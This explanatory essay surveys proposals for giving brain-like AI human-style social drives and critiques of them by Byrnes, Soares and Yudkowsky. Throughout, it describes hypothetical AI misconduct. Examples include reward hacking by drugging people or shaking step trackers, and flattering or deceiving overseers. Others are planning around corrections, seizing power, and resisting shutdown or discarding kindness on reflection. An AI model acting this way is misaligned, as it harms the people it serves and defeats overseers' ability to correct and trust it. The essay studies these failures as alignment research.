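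*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, the study that USC Dornsife described, provides some experimental support for the reader's idea. In four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, volunteers still cared more about another person after the rewards for that person's joy had ended. The reward was money, which has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. So an attachment can outlast the benefit that created it, at least for a while, and Byrnes's comparison with winter coats is too simple.

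But the effect was subtle, and the volunteers were adults who presumably had working social drives. The money may only have made the other person seem more like a friend, and those existing drives could then have produced the concern. Pavlov's dogs kept salivating for a while after the food stopped coming, but they gradually stopped, and the concern might fade in the same way. The experiment would support the shard theorists' hope for machines only if it worked on a learner with no social rewards at all and the concern lasted through many unrewarded encounters.

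### Would a loving family be enough?

Byrnes's introductory series argues that a good childhood would not be enough to make an AI kind, even if values grow out of experience, because the effect of an upbringing also depends on innate drives. Its examples include wolves and chimpanzees that people have raised at home, and it jokingly invites readers to try raising a rock.

When he revised the series in January 2026, Byrnes added an argument that applies even to an AI that responds well to its upbringing. Parents often shape a child's behaviour while she lives with them, but after she moves to a distant city she may find that other habits and beliefs suit her better. A brain-like AGI would also go on learning after the childhood its developers chose for it, in a world they didn't choose. Byrnes expects it to settle into whatever suits that world and its own reward function. He suggests that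 developers start by mostly forgetting about childhood.

He then qualifies this, noting that people who grow up in very different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life, perhaps because nobody lives long enough to try all the alternatives. An AGI might do something irreversible before its desires had time to settle. It might also be able to edit its own code to lock in its early desires, which no person can do. This last possibility helps the shard theorists' case, because later experience would be less likely to change such an AI's values than Mia's. But the AI could lock in bad values just as thoroughly, so its early training would have to instill good ones the first time.

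Raising an AI in a human family would also be slow. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run at 1,000 times human speed, which would let it get 20 years of experience in about a week. But its family would still talk at human speed. If a proper upbringing took 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take about 30 weeks even if someone talked to the AI day and night. Several copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned, but a company that left the family out would still have an advantage. Byrnes suspects that children learn more by watching people than by interacting with them, and that an AI might get most of what it needs from videos played at high speed.

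In a 2017 paper on the safety of brain-like AI, Jilk and colleagues proposed that researchers figure out human social instincts and install them in an AGI before raising it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work, but doubts that it is necessary or practical.

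## Could developers build such drives into a machine?

Programmers would have to write an AI's initial reward function before anyone could raise it in a loving family, as Jilk and colleagues proposed. Several leading AI researchers have suggested what that function should include. Their proposals are simpler than Byrnes's, and he has argued at length that two of these proposals would produce a ruthless AI.

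### LeCun's hardwired objectives

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sketched a brain-inspired AI in his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its Intrinsic Cost module would compute a single number for how uncomfortable the AI is, and the AI would plan its actions to keep that number low over the long run. Programmers would fix the module in advance, and neither learning nor anyone outside could change it. This is meant to stop the AI from drifting towards bad behaviour.

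LeCun suggested terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, and others for how a robot responds to people. A robot could feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", enjoy company and praise, and find people's pain unpleasant. He described a similar idea, called "objective-driven AI", on LinkedIn in August 2025. Illuminem quoted his two main guardrails as "submission to humans" and "empathy". The Decoder reported that he would add many simple rules, such as not running people over, and that he compared these built-in goals to animal instincts.

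LeCun, like Byrnes, wants innate social drives, but in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write them as code. LeCun's paper gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes filled in the details himself, admitting that LeCun might have meant something else. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame out of ten on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it is in company, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to give the same scores. The programmers then freeze the network and put it in the module, with the pain score counting against the total.

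A pleasant family dinner might score 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 9 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain. With equal weights, its total is 8 + 7 + 9 + 2 − 1 = 25. Byrnes imagines that the AI instead straps people to beds and puts them on morphine and heroin drips, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. This could score 10 on each of the first four questions and 0 for pain, for a total of 40, the highest possible.

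Byrnes doesn't claim that the AI would certainly do this, since he knows heroin would feel good and still doesn't try to get any. But the AI would have to rely on two sets of guesses about unfamiliar situations. The frozen network would have to mark scenes unlike any that people had marked for it, and the AI's learned values would have to judge plans unlike any it had tried. An AI that searches widely for good plans is likely to find places where these guesses are wrong. For example, it might edit a film of happy people until some odd texture in the picture earned a very high mark, then play the film on a loop. It could then do harm to stop somebody from turning the film off.

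The selfish terms add to the problem. An AI that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people refuse to recharge it, and one that craves novelty has a reason to stop people from giving it dull work. Programmers could leave out the dislike of a low battery, but Byrnes thinks an AI may need curiosity to learn at all.

Byrnes expected the defence that LeCun's paper was an early sketch in which every part was vague. In response, he asks readers to imagine a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species, with only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people. He thinks that question should come before the rest of the work. Another writer was more hopeful about LeCun's design. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the design that might meet Byrnes's objections.

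### Silver and Sutton's rewards from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect future AI to learn mostly from its own experience, because AI trained on human data is approaching its limits. Byrnes agrees with them about this but not about how to make such an AI do what people want.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an action. For example, a person would eat a cake and report whether it was tasty, rather than judge the recipe in advance. If a user asked the AI to improve her fitness, a neural network could turn her request into a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and steps. The AI would pursue this reward, and the reward function would change as she reported how satisfied she was.

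Silver and Sutton think this would let people correct mistakes as they went along. If an AI was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people change the goals they set each other when someone games them. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and Silver said in a podcast that he didn't want to claim they had the answers.

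In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes describes how an AI could earn these rewards in ways nobody wants. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the AI could attach it to a paint shaker. It could drug her to make her sleep longer, or threaten to kill her if she ever stops exercising. If her satisfaction is part of the reward, it could force her to say she is satisfied.

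Silver and Sutton could answer that the user's feedback would steer the reward function away from all this. Byrnes guesses that they mean something like a mixture of 100 measurable quantities, such as body mass index and company profits, weighted by her feedback. He argues that this doesn't help if every mixture is dangerous, a situation he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit".

One reader thought AI researchers would find Byrnes's examples unconvincing, because an AI whose values are still forming is too weak to force anyone to give good feedback and would get bad feedback for trying. The objection is fair and resembles Turner's argument that an agent doesn't necessarily come to want its reward. But an AI that had learned to value signs of satisfaction might still find new ways to produce them once it was stronger. Feedback also works only as long as the AI lets people act on it. Byrnes expects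 programmers to fix bad behaviour by trial and error for quite a while, until an AI is clever enough to foresee their corrections and plan around them.

Byrnes's theory of human drives gives him a reason to doubt that a reward function combining measurements such as heart rates and exam results can produce kindness, though he hasn't proved that every mixture is dangerous. In his theory, Anna's reward when Ruth cheers up depends partly on what Anna is thinking. A reward function can't respond to the AI's thoughts unless it has some way to read them, however many measurements it combines.

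### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, made a third proposal at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported his suggestion that AI should protect people as a mother protects her baby. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said that "a mother being controlled by her baby" was the only model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He said he didn't know how to do this technically, but thought researchers had to work on it.

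According to Palmer, Hinton also expected most AIs with the instinct to keep it, because they would care whether people lived. He was still making the case in 2026, when TechCentral.ie (2026) reported his call for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". His reason was that you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. But Hinton told CNN that trying to make AI submit was misguided, while submission is one of LeCun's two guardrails.

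The experiments on mice support Hinton's belief that evolution can build in parental care. They also suggest that such care can be quite specific, since a male mouse that looks after pups at one time in his life may attack them at another. An instinct to care for babies might also not suit adults. A mother takes a knife away from her baby however much he wants it, and most adults would object if an AI treated them that way.

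Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* doesn't discuss Hinton's proposal, but it comments briefly on the broader idea that AI needs to love humanity. Byrnes says it doesn't matter much to him whether this is true, because he thinks engineering love is not interestingly different from engineering Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If he is right, developers who preferred Hinton's goal would still have to solve much the same problem.

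### Byrnes's three ingredients

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that somebody has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and used this to build a brain-like AGI. The AGI is already powerful and, so far, ruthless. Other groups are probably a few months to two years behind. The programmers ask Byrnes what to put in the reward function, and although the situation alarms him, he considers the question.

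His answer requires three things: the AI must have concepts of human feelings that the reward function can read, it must use those concepts when it thinks about real people, and the resulting thoughts must produce rewards.

The hardest part would be finding the relevant concepts inside the AI. A capable AI would surely learn what sadness is, but its concept would be one unlabelled pattern among millions, like the entry for "Ruth is sad" in Anna's cortex. Byrnes considers two main ways to find the pattern.

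The biological route copies the brain. The AI would have something like human emotions and would learn to recognise them in itself. A learned predictor could then respond when the same concept came up in a thought about somebody else, as Anna's does when she briefly feels an echo of Ruth's misery. On the interpretability route, the AI would watch many people, perhaps on YouTube, and form concepts of their feelings because those concepts help it predict what people will do. Programmers would then find the concepts inside the AI and label them.

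| | Biological route | Interpretability route |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI learns what sadness is | It has a similar state itself | It watches sad people |
| How the reward function finds the concept | A predictor learns it from the AI's own states | Programmers find it and label it |
| What developers need first | A design for human-like emotions | A reliable way to read the AI's concepts |
| A likely difficulty | The AI's feelings may not match people's | The labels may become wrong as the AI learns |

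Byrnes leans towards the interpretability route. Its attraction is that an AI wouldn't need to feel grief to care about people who do. But he worries about keeping the labels accurate. If programmers keep correcting the AI with new examples, it may eventually reach situations where the examples no longer mean what the programmers intended. If they stop, its understanding of the world will change and the old labels may no longer fit. He also isn't sure whether his preferred source of honesty would work in an AI without human-like emotions.

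He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand. They could easily list the emotions, but the list would be of little use without the connections between an emotion like sadness and faces, voices, funerals and failed exams. He thinks an AI has to learn those connections.

### Getting the AI to notice people

An AI could have a good concept of sadness and never apply it to the person in front of it, just as a surgeon may think about an artery for hours without thinking about how the patient feels. For the second ingredient, Byrnes would therefore copy humans, whose innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person and make the brain attend to them. Ordinary machine learning can already supply some of these detectors, such as one for human speech. Byrnes would probably also reward the AI for paying attention to people, at least a little.

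The detectors would affect who or what the AI cared about. If they missed some people, the AI might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. If they responded too readily, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Learning and motives also play a part. For example, Byrnes notes that some people regard bees as little machines until they read an essay or their friends begin to care about bees.

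Byrnes's instinct is to tune the detectors to people and leave out other animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and Byrnes says people mostly want this "when it's costless". Treating farm animals well usually costs money, so that is a large qualification. Anyone who thinks people treat animals badly has a reason to want the detectors to cover animals too, which makes the choice of detectors moral as well as technical.

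The third ingredient turns the AI's thoughts about people's feelings into rewards. Watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward, because the AI would see people who were happy or in pain. Approval Reward would require interacting with live people, because people in videos wouldn't be reacting to the AI. Byrnes suggests plain conversation, in which someone asks the AI to solve a problem, it does so, and the person says "great!"

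The programmers could choose whose approval counted by using software that recognised particular people. Parents have no such control, and Byrnes observes that they can't stop their teenagers from admiring bad people. But this control would also give the programmers a great deal of power, since an AI that wanted the approval of only a few people might learn to share their prejudices.

### Which drives would Byrnes install?

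Byrnes believes people have many social drives, including ones for play, love, lust and being feared. He thinks most of them are basically useless for making AI safe. He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and would probably leave out the two spiteful drives, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward.

Leaving out spite looks easy in his theory, because one signal determines whether the AI treats someone as a friend or an enemy. Programmers could fix this signal to always be positive. When Anna's rival Mark missed a promotion, her reward was −1 × 0.5 × (−6) = +3. If the signal had been fixed at +1, her reward would have been −3, and she would have felt sorry for him. Her reward for making him fume would also have changed, from +4.5 to −4.5.

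Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough. He is more concerned that it might not recognise spite in other people, since on the biological route the AI recognises a feeling in others partly through having had it. He suggests that developers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find the concept in some other way.

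Sympathy Reward by itself would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to give people as much pleasure as possible might strap them to tables and put them on heroin drips. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes had used the heroin example against LeCun, and he accepts that it also applies to the drive he favours. Reading people's feelings more accurately wouldn't help, because the people on the drips might really be feeling pleasure.

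Byrnes thinks most people would hate this future, and he wants an AI that lets people live as they choose. He relies on Approval Reward to restrain the AI. He thinks it leads people to feel pride, respect what others want and want to follow norms. An AI with desires like these would dislike the thought of being the sort of AI that drugs people against their will, however much pleasure the drug gave them.

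Approval Reward also matters because developers would want to believe what the AI tells them. Suppose they ask a ruthless AI for a plan to make later AIs safe. If its goal is to please them with its answer today, it will write whatever convinces them, and people often find bad plans convincing. If its goal is to please them in the long run, it has a reason to seize power and alter their minds. Byrnes sees no other way to avoid these problems than to give the AI something like scrupulous honesty, and he thinks the only way to do that is through pride.

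### How strong should sympathy be?

Because the two drives can conflict, their relative strength matters. Byrnes presents the argument as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that extremely strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so there should be a range in between where it does some good without taking over. The pessimist answers that this argument isn't airtight and doesn't help much if nobody knows where the range is.

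An invented example suggests what could go wrong. Suppose an AI has sympathy of strength *s* and is considering three actions. Cheering up a lonely man would give him 4 points of pleasure but take 2 points of effort. Drugging him against his will would give him 10 points of pleasure but offend the AI's pride by 20 points. The third action is drugging ten people.

| Plan | Pull of sympathy | Points against | The AI does it if |
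|---|---|---|---|
| Cheer up one man | 4*s* | 2 | *s* is above 0.5 |
| Drug one man | 10*s* | 20 | *s* is above 2 |
| Drug ten people, if each one offends its pride | 100*s* | 200 | *s* is above 2 |
| Drug ten people, if its pride ignores numbers | 100*s* | 20 | *s* is above 0.2 |

For the first three plans, any strength between 0.5 and 2 works well, because the AI helps the lonely man and drugs nobody. No strength works well for the last plan, because sympathy strong enough to make the AI cheer up one man is more than strong enough to make it drug ten. A range that worked while the AI dealt with one person at a time could therefore disappear when it had power over many.

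The optimist could reply that some people would refuse to drug anyone, however much pleasure the drug would cause. If pride led the AI to reject the plan outright, no amount of sympathy could outweigh it. But developers would then depend on the AI developing that kind of pride.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

Pride can attach to almost anything, so developers would need a way to make sure the AI took pride in honesty. Byrnes describes two ways to do this, which he regards as the ends of a spectrum, and illustrates them with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

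On the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is wonderful. He enjoys their approval, real or imagined, and in time he comes to see himself as a connoisseur. Walking becomes part of Anna's self-image in the same way if her friends admire walkers.

On the desire-first route, Bob starts by loving the taste of wine. When he meets someone who is enthusiastic about it, or sees such a person in a film, his own excitement turns into a kind of admiration for that person. He comes to admire people who know about wine and to care about their approval. Since they would presumably approve of a fellow connoisseur, Approval Reward makes him proud to be one.

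Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may lead to the same result. People who love something tend to feel that others will be delighted by it too. He used to explain this as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a clever AI would soon correct. He now suspects that thoughts about one's own feelings and thoughts about other people's feelings affect each other directly, without any false belief. If so, the effect is more likely to last in an intelligent AI. He is still quite uncertain about this and thinks it is important to settle.

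To make an AI honest by the person-first route, developers could have it seek the approval of someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. But Hugh can approve only of what he sees. Suppose he praises 100 of the AI's answers, of which 90 are honest and 10 are flattering errors that he doesn't notice. The AI is more likely to learn to please Hugh than to be honest, because all 100 rewarded answers pleased him and only 90 were honest. It would then lie when that pleases him more.

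Byrnes doubts that an AI would learn real honesty early enough for developers to fix its values before it discovered deception. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. An AI that is learning to predict people will pay attention to how it comes across, since this affects what they do next.

The desire-first route would start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These desires don't make an AI safe by themselves, since an AI with almost any goal benefits from understanding the world. But just as Bob's love of wine made him admire connoisseurs, the AI's love of understanding might make it admire people who think clearly and explain what they have found. It would then take pride in being honest and clear itself. Byrnes thinks compassion can spread in a similar way, because everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and may come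 to admire compassion and take pride in their own.

Byrnes's main example is himself. He attributes his scrupulous honesty, and his urge to share what he has figured out, to his hatred of confusion. He says that annoying someone by disagreeing in public hardly bothers him if he is confident he is right. If he mainly wanted approval, it should bother him a good deal.

One of Byrnes's readers suspected that people like this often seek status without realising it, at least when they choose what to argue about. Byrnes replied that people can feel pride without expecting status, as when they stand up for a principle though they expect everyone to scorn them for it. That is a good answer to the claim that all pride is disguised status-seeking, but it doesn't show how often a love of understanding leads to honesty. A spy may love solving puzzles but keep the answers to himself, and a swindler may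 be fascinated by how people think. The desire-first route also requires the AI to admire people who share the truth, but a curious AI might admire a brilliant liar.

Byrnes would keep some role for approval from real people. The AI is supposed to share its ideas with them, and although wanting their approval can encourage flattery, it can also encourage good things such as respect for democratic fairness. He expects to need a rather messy mixture. He also wonders whether there is a third route, possible only with an AI, in which programmers would find its self-image inside its learned model and edit it directly, but he doesn't know what this would involve.

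He hopes for an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change them, and it would think about how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is currently his favourite because the others he can think of seem even worse.

### What is still missing?

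Byrnes says the plan is far from finished. Either route to the first ingredient would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, and researchers have only parts of one. He thinks they might be able to build one from a complete map of the connections in a human brain, though interpreting the map would take a great deal of work. He doesn't know whether a partial model would be good enough.

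The right balance between the drives is also unknown. Byrnes finds the effects of Sympathy Reward hard to predict, those of Approval Reward harder, and those of the two combined harder still. Human experience is only a limited guide, because an AI would grow up so differently from a human and could become far more powerful than the people around it.

Byrnes doesn't yet have a finished plan, which would list its assumptions and include a way to test each one before anyone relied on it. He reports no working version of the three ingredients. Yoshida and Man, and separately Sanyal, ran food-sharing experiments that tested a much simpler mechanism related to Sympathy Reward. A person's happiness is much harder to define than a partner's energy level, and none of these agents had anything like pride.

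Byrnes's next project is to study why people's personalities differ. He believes much of the difference comes from genes that adjust the strength of innate drives, rather like settings in an AI's source code. If he could work out which settings tend to produce adults who are driven to find out what is true, and which tend to produce adults who mainly tell people what they want to hear, developers would have a better idea of how strong to make each drive. But he would still have to allow for culture, and for the difference between a person and an AI with the same settings.

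## Why do pessimists think installed drives would still fail?

Even if developers built something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AI, it might start out kind but not stay that way, or its kindness might differ from the human sort in ways that nobody noticed in time. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares gave four reasons to expect trouble. He was answering people who hoped that niceness would appear during training, so not all of his reasons count against Byrnes, who wants to build it in on purpose.

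| Soares's claim | Force against waiting for niceness to appear | Force against building it |
|---|---|---|
| Other traits could have done kindness's evolutionary work | Strong | Very weak |
| Human kindness is full of contingent detail | Strong if most of the details matter | Weaker, because developers can study the human design |
| Empathy may depend on people modelling others with the machinery they use for themselves | Strong | Strong against copying the human circuit, weaker against other designs |
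| Reflection may discard what training instilled | Strong | Strong |

### Other ways to win trust

As Soares pointed out, human ancestors could have gained the same trust and alliances that kindness brought them by having easily readable minds or a reputation for honesty, so they didn't need to evolve kindness in particular.

He and Yudkowsky took this further in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given these aliens exact instincts about kinship, so that each knew one neighbour shared 50 per cent of its ancestry and another only 12.5 per cent. They could have formed alliances by explicit agreement without ever feeling warmly towards a stranger. Human ancestors weren't clever enough to work this way.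 Their feelings for friends, partners and relatives blurred into general goodwill, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as a shortcut evolution happened to take.

One of Soares's readers replied that nobody knows how kindness helped people form alliances (Soares himself wrote "presumably"). The reader added that experiments should settle whether agents in suitable surroundings become nice. But if developers put a reward for other people's happiness into an AI, it makes no difference to Byrnes's argument whether evolution could have managed without one.

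### How much detail does kindness need?

Suppose Ruth borrows money from Anna and doesn't pay it back. How much should Anna weigh Ruth's wishes against her own, and how long should she be patient? How does she protect herself from people who only pretend to be friends? Which kinds of cheating does she notice, and when does she stop being a friend and merely leave Ruth alone? People have rough answers to these questions, and Soares thinks a very different mind would answer them differently. An AI could adopt some of its partners' goals as its own and still not be what people would call nice.

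How much this matters depends on how many possible answers people could live with. Suppose each of the five questions has ten possible answers, which makes 100,000 combinations. If people could live with eight answers to each question, about a third of the combinations would be nice enough. If they could live with only two, about one in 3,000 would be. Soares's list of details doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

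He was particularly worried about details that would show up late. People know that power corrupts and roughly what to look for, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way, and nobody would be watching for it.

*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that human values depend on accidents of culture as well as biology. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christianity's belief in the equality of souls played a real part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every course of history would have led people to care about all of humanity. They would be saddened but not shocked if they learned that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They think such care is much less likely still in an AI that nobody designed to be kind.

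A critic in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a later post by Soares, was unconvinced by a list of about ten such contingencies. The critic thought the argument assumed that kindness is very strange, and so unlikely to come from any other process. This complaint is reasonable, because a list of the accidents that led to human kindness doesn't show how many other histories would have led to something similar. Eyes evolved many times, even though the history of each kind of eye is full of accidents.

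People who want to build kindness into AI can also use an argument from a reader who had reviewed most of the shard-theory posts. The reader argued that anyone who understands the design of human minds can ignore the history behind it. Developers could, the reader thought, reproduce the design's effects with ordinary AI tools, without DNA, slow neurons or a shortage of calories. The reader also didn't think the everyday niceness of 2022 was the right target.

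This reply deals with the history, but developers would still have to find out which design details matter. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a handful of humanlike drives would not be enough. An AI that shared every human value except the liking for novelty might give people the same perfect day forever. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, even a wish to destroy humanity. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could also distort its concern. People who love nature would still remove some of its parasites if they could, and an AI that was fond of humans might similarly want to edit humans.

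These are examples, not predictions, and according to the same page, developers could still hit the target in principle. They might not have to list every human value, because they could aim for an AI that wants to do what people mean. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers might find a way if they had many decades and unlimited retries. So they don't quite reject Byrnes's engineering claim, but they expect developers to be in too much of a hurry, and Byrnes largely agrees.

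Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) questions whether developers need to hit so small a target. He agrees that strange motives are dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. But he thinks developers can avoid building that kind of AI, and that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. This is more convincing for AI of moderate ability, which is what Carlsmith mainly has in mind, but Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AGI capable of anything very important would be a short step from one that could take over the world.

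### Does empathy need a human mind?

Most people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this began when human ancestors needed to predict one another, to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but these ancestors had similar brains, so each could use their own as a template. To guess what someone else was thinking, they briefly pretended to be that person. The pretence wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

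An AI has to learn about people as something unlike itself, because it doesn't begin with a humanlike brain to use as a template and has no toes or nerves that signal pain. It could become excellent at predicting when people will wince without doing anything like wincing itself. Soares joked that someone who knew only biology might expect every powerful machine to taste good when cooked. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they expect every mind to develop empathy, because human minds are the only examples they have.

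The reviewer of the shard-theory posts answered that if empathy depends on a particular design feature, developers now know they need to build it. The reviewer also expected AI to model itself and others in similar ways, because this is an easy shortcut of the kind machine learning tends to produce. Millidge's theory of empathy relies on a similar overlap between models of oneself and of others.

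Soares's point is a bigger problem for some ways of building the drives than for others. In Byrnes's theory, Anna feels an echo of Ruth's misery because her brain has learned from her own misery. An AI would therefore need something like human misery before developers could copy this circuit, and Byrnes accepted in 2022 that this was one reason not to copy the human drives exactly. The interpretability route avoids this requirement, but it makes the AI's kindness depend on the accuracy of the programmers' labels.

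### What would survive reflection?

Soares's last claim is the most serious for Byrnes, because it applies even if the drives work. A capable AI will probably notice conflicts among its goals and try to resolve them, and the outcome may depend heavily on how it does so.

In one of Soares's examples, an AI is nice only to people who are smiling in front of its camera. Suppose the AI's concern counts 4 points for a person it can see and 1 point for a person it can't, and that it could gain 3 points by harming either. It would harm only the people it can't see. If it decides that this is inconsistent and that it should treat everyone alike, it could do so in at least two ways. It could extend the concern it has for visible people to everybody, and then it would harm no one. Or it could average its concern over everyone alive, nearly all of whom are out of sight. The result would be about 1 point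 each, and it would start to harm the people in front of it too.

In another example, an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but not when it reasons abstractly about strategy. It might decide that the abstract reasoning is correct and replace its kindness with tools that win cooperation just as well. Soares admitted that each of his examples was implausible by itself. To show that such changes happen, he described a person who greatly enjoys sneering at rivals but has a slight doubt about it. After enough thought, the person may act on the doubt and stop, even though the pleasure was much stronger. Reflection would make this person kinder, but it could make an AI less kind.

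*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, also in the book's supplement, addresses the hope that an intelligent AI would correct any unkindness it found in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would correct whatever it regarded as a flaw, which might not include unkindness. They argue that a serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined is likely to become more dangerous. Even if developers had given an AI some humane goals, they add, it might undo that work in an afternoon.

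But the shard-theory reviewer's reply to Soares starts from the same premise, that an AI judges changes to itself by its current values. An agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid any change that it expects to destroy its altruism. Palmer reported that Hinton expects the same of most of his AI mothers. Byrnes gave a more fanciful example in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. If he loved the moon and a villain was about to blow it up, he wouldn't alter his mind to believe that the moon was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by his present love of the real moon. A reader remarked that people fail at this all the time.

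Yudkowsky and Soares even supply an argument that Byrnes could use. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* describes an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The AI sees that keeping this goal will lead to the enormous cheesecakes it wants, so it has no reason to change the goal. By the same reasoning, a kind AI that wants people to flourish will see that they are more likely to flourish if it goes on wanting this.

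A drive can influence an AI without the AI wanting to keep it. The same page discusses curiosity, which people tend to value for its own sake. An AI might have an impulse to explore without valuing that impulse. Once it could calculate what new information was worth, it might remove the impulse as a crude tool it no longer needed. It could also remove kindness if that was only an impulse. The shard-theory reviewer granted that there may be a dangerous period when an AI has begun to care about others but doesn't yet approve of caring, and that getting it through safely is probably not easy.

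*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would keep the same goals when given the choice to modify itself. The paper suggests this may be hard to achieve. As an example, it cites early research that looked for an agent with its own goal that was indifferent to whether people shut it down. The researchers found no such agent whose indifference would last. This is difficult because an agent can't finish its work once someone has switched it off. Kindness may be easier to keep than indifference to shutdown, because a kind AI's goal gives it a reason to protect its kindness.

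Byrnes told Soares in 2022 that he strongly agreed things could go wrong here. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he thinks his plans would be reflectively stable if they worked at all, but that he hasn't thought about it very carefully. Approval Reward might help, because someone who takes pride in being compassionate has a reason to stay compassionate. But pride in something else could do harm. The AI that Byrnes currently favours would take pride in clear thinking, and it might come to see its sympathy as a bias that a clear thinker ought to overcome. It would then resemble the AI in Soares's example, which trusts its abstract reasoning.

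### Whom would the AI care about?

Byrnes himself fears, among other things, that an AI with working social drives would apply them to the wrong beings, leaving out some people or including teddy bears.

Programmers can choose the detectors an AI first uses to recognise people, but those detectors don't determine whether it will empathise with them. Byrnes thinks people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that they tend to do whichever feels better. An AI whose decisions affected millions of people would have many painful thoughts, which it could avoid either by helping those people or by ceasing to think of them as people.

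Culture can also change which things seem alive to people. Byrnes speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until roughly 1300 to 800 BC. Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, people's sense of what was alive changed a great deal within a few centuries, while their innate detectors stayed much the same.

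One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that concern can also fade with geographical or ideological distance. The reader imagined an AI devoted to one country's national security, which would care about people but very little about foreigners. How much distant people count depends on how quickly concern fades. Suppose someone at a distance of 1 unit counts fully, and a million people live at a distance of 10 units. If concern falls with the square of distance, the million count as much as 10,000 people at 1 unit. If it falls with the fourth power, they count as much as 100. An AI whose concern fades this way could pass any test of kindness that involved only the people near it.

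### What happens when nobody can catch it?

Byrnes spent a long time undecided about whether norm-following depends on a small chance of getting caught. He presents this indecision as an argument between a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly seek prestige, and hide this from themselves because hiding it helps. Byrnes thinks that the motive is real but that the theory explains less than its supporters believe. A superintelligence with the same motive could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human brain can now. Honesty might fail too, because Byrnes is put off lying by the image of getting caught, which comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies for which the idea of getting caught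 was as incoherent as "a static spinning spherical octagon". The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, but can't make a superintelligence nice to humans.

The optimist answers that some of the desires that grow out of Approval Reward aren't about getting anything. A man who wants to live up to a cartoon hero has no reason to brainwash the hero, who doesn't exist. The pessimist replies that this kind of pride may need occasional contact with real people to last. People who spend too long alone can become unhinged, and so can people with unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though he is only one man and, as Byrnes says, his power wasn't absolute. The optimist adds that if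 people need this contact, researchers might find out why and build an AI that doesn't need it.

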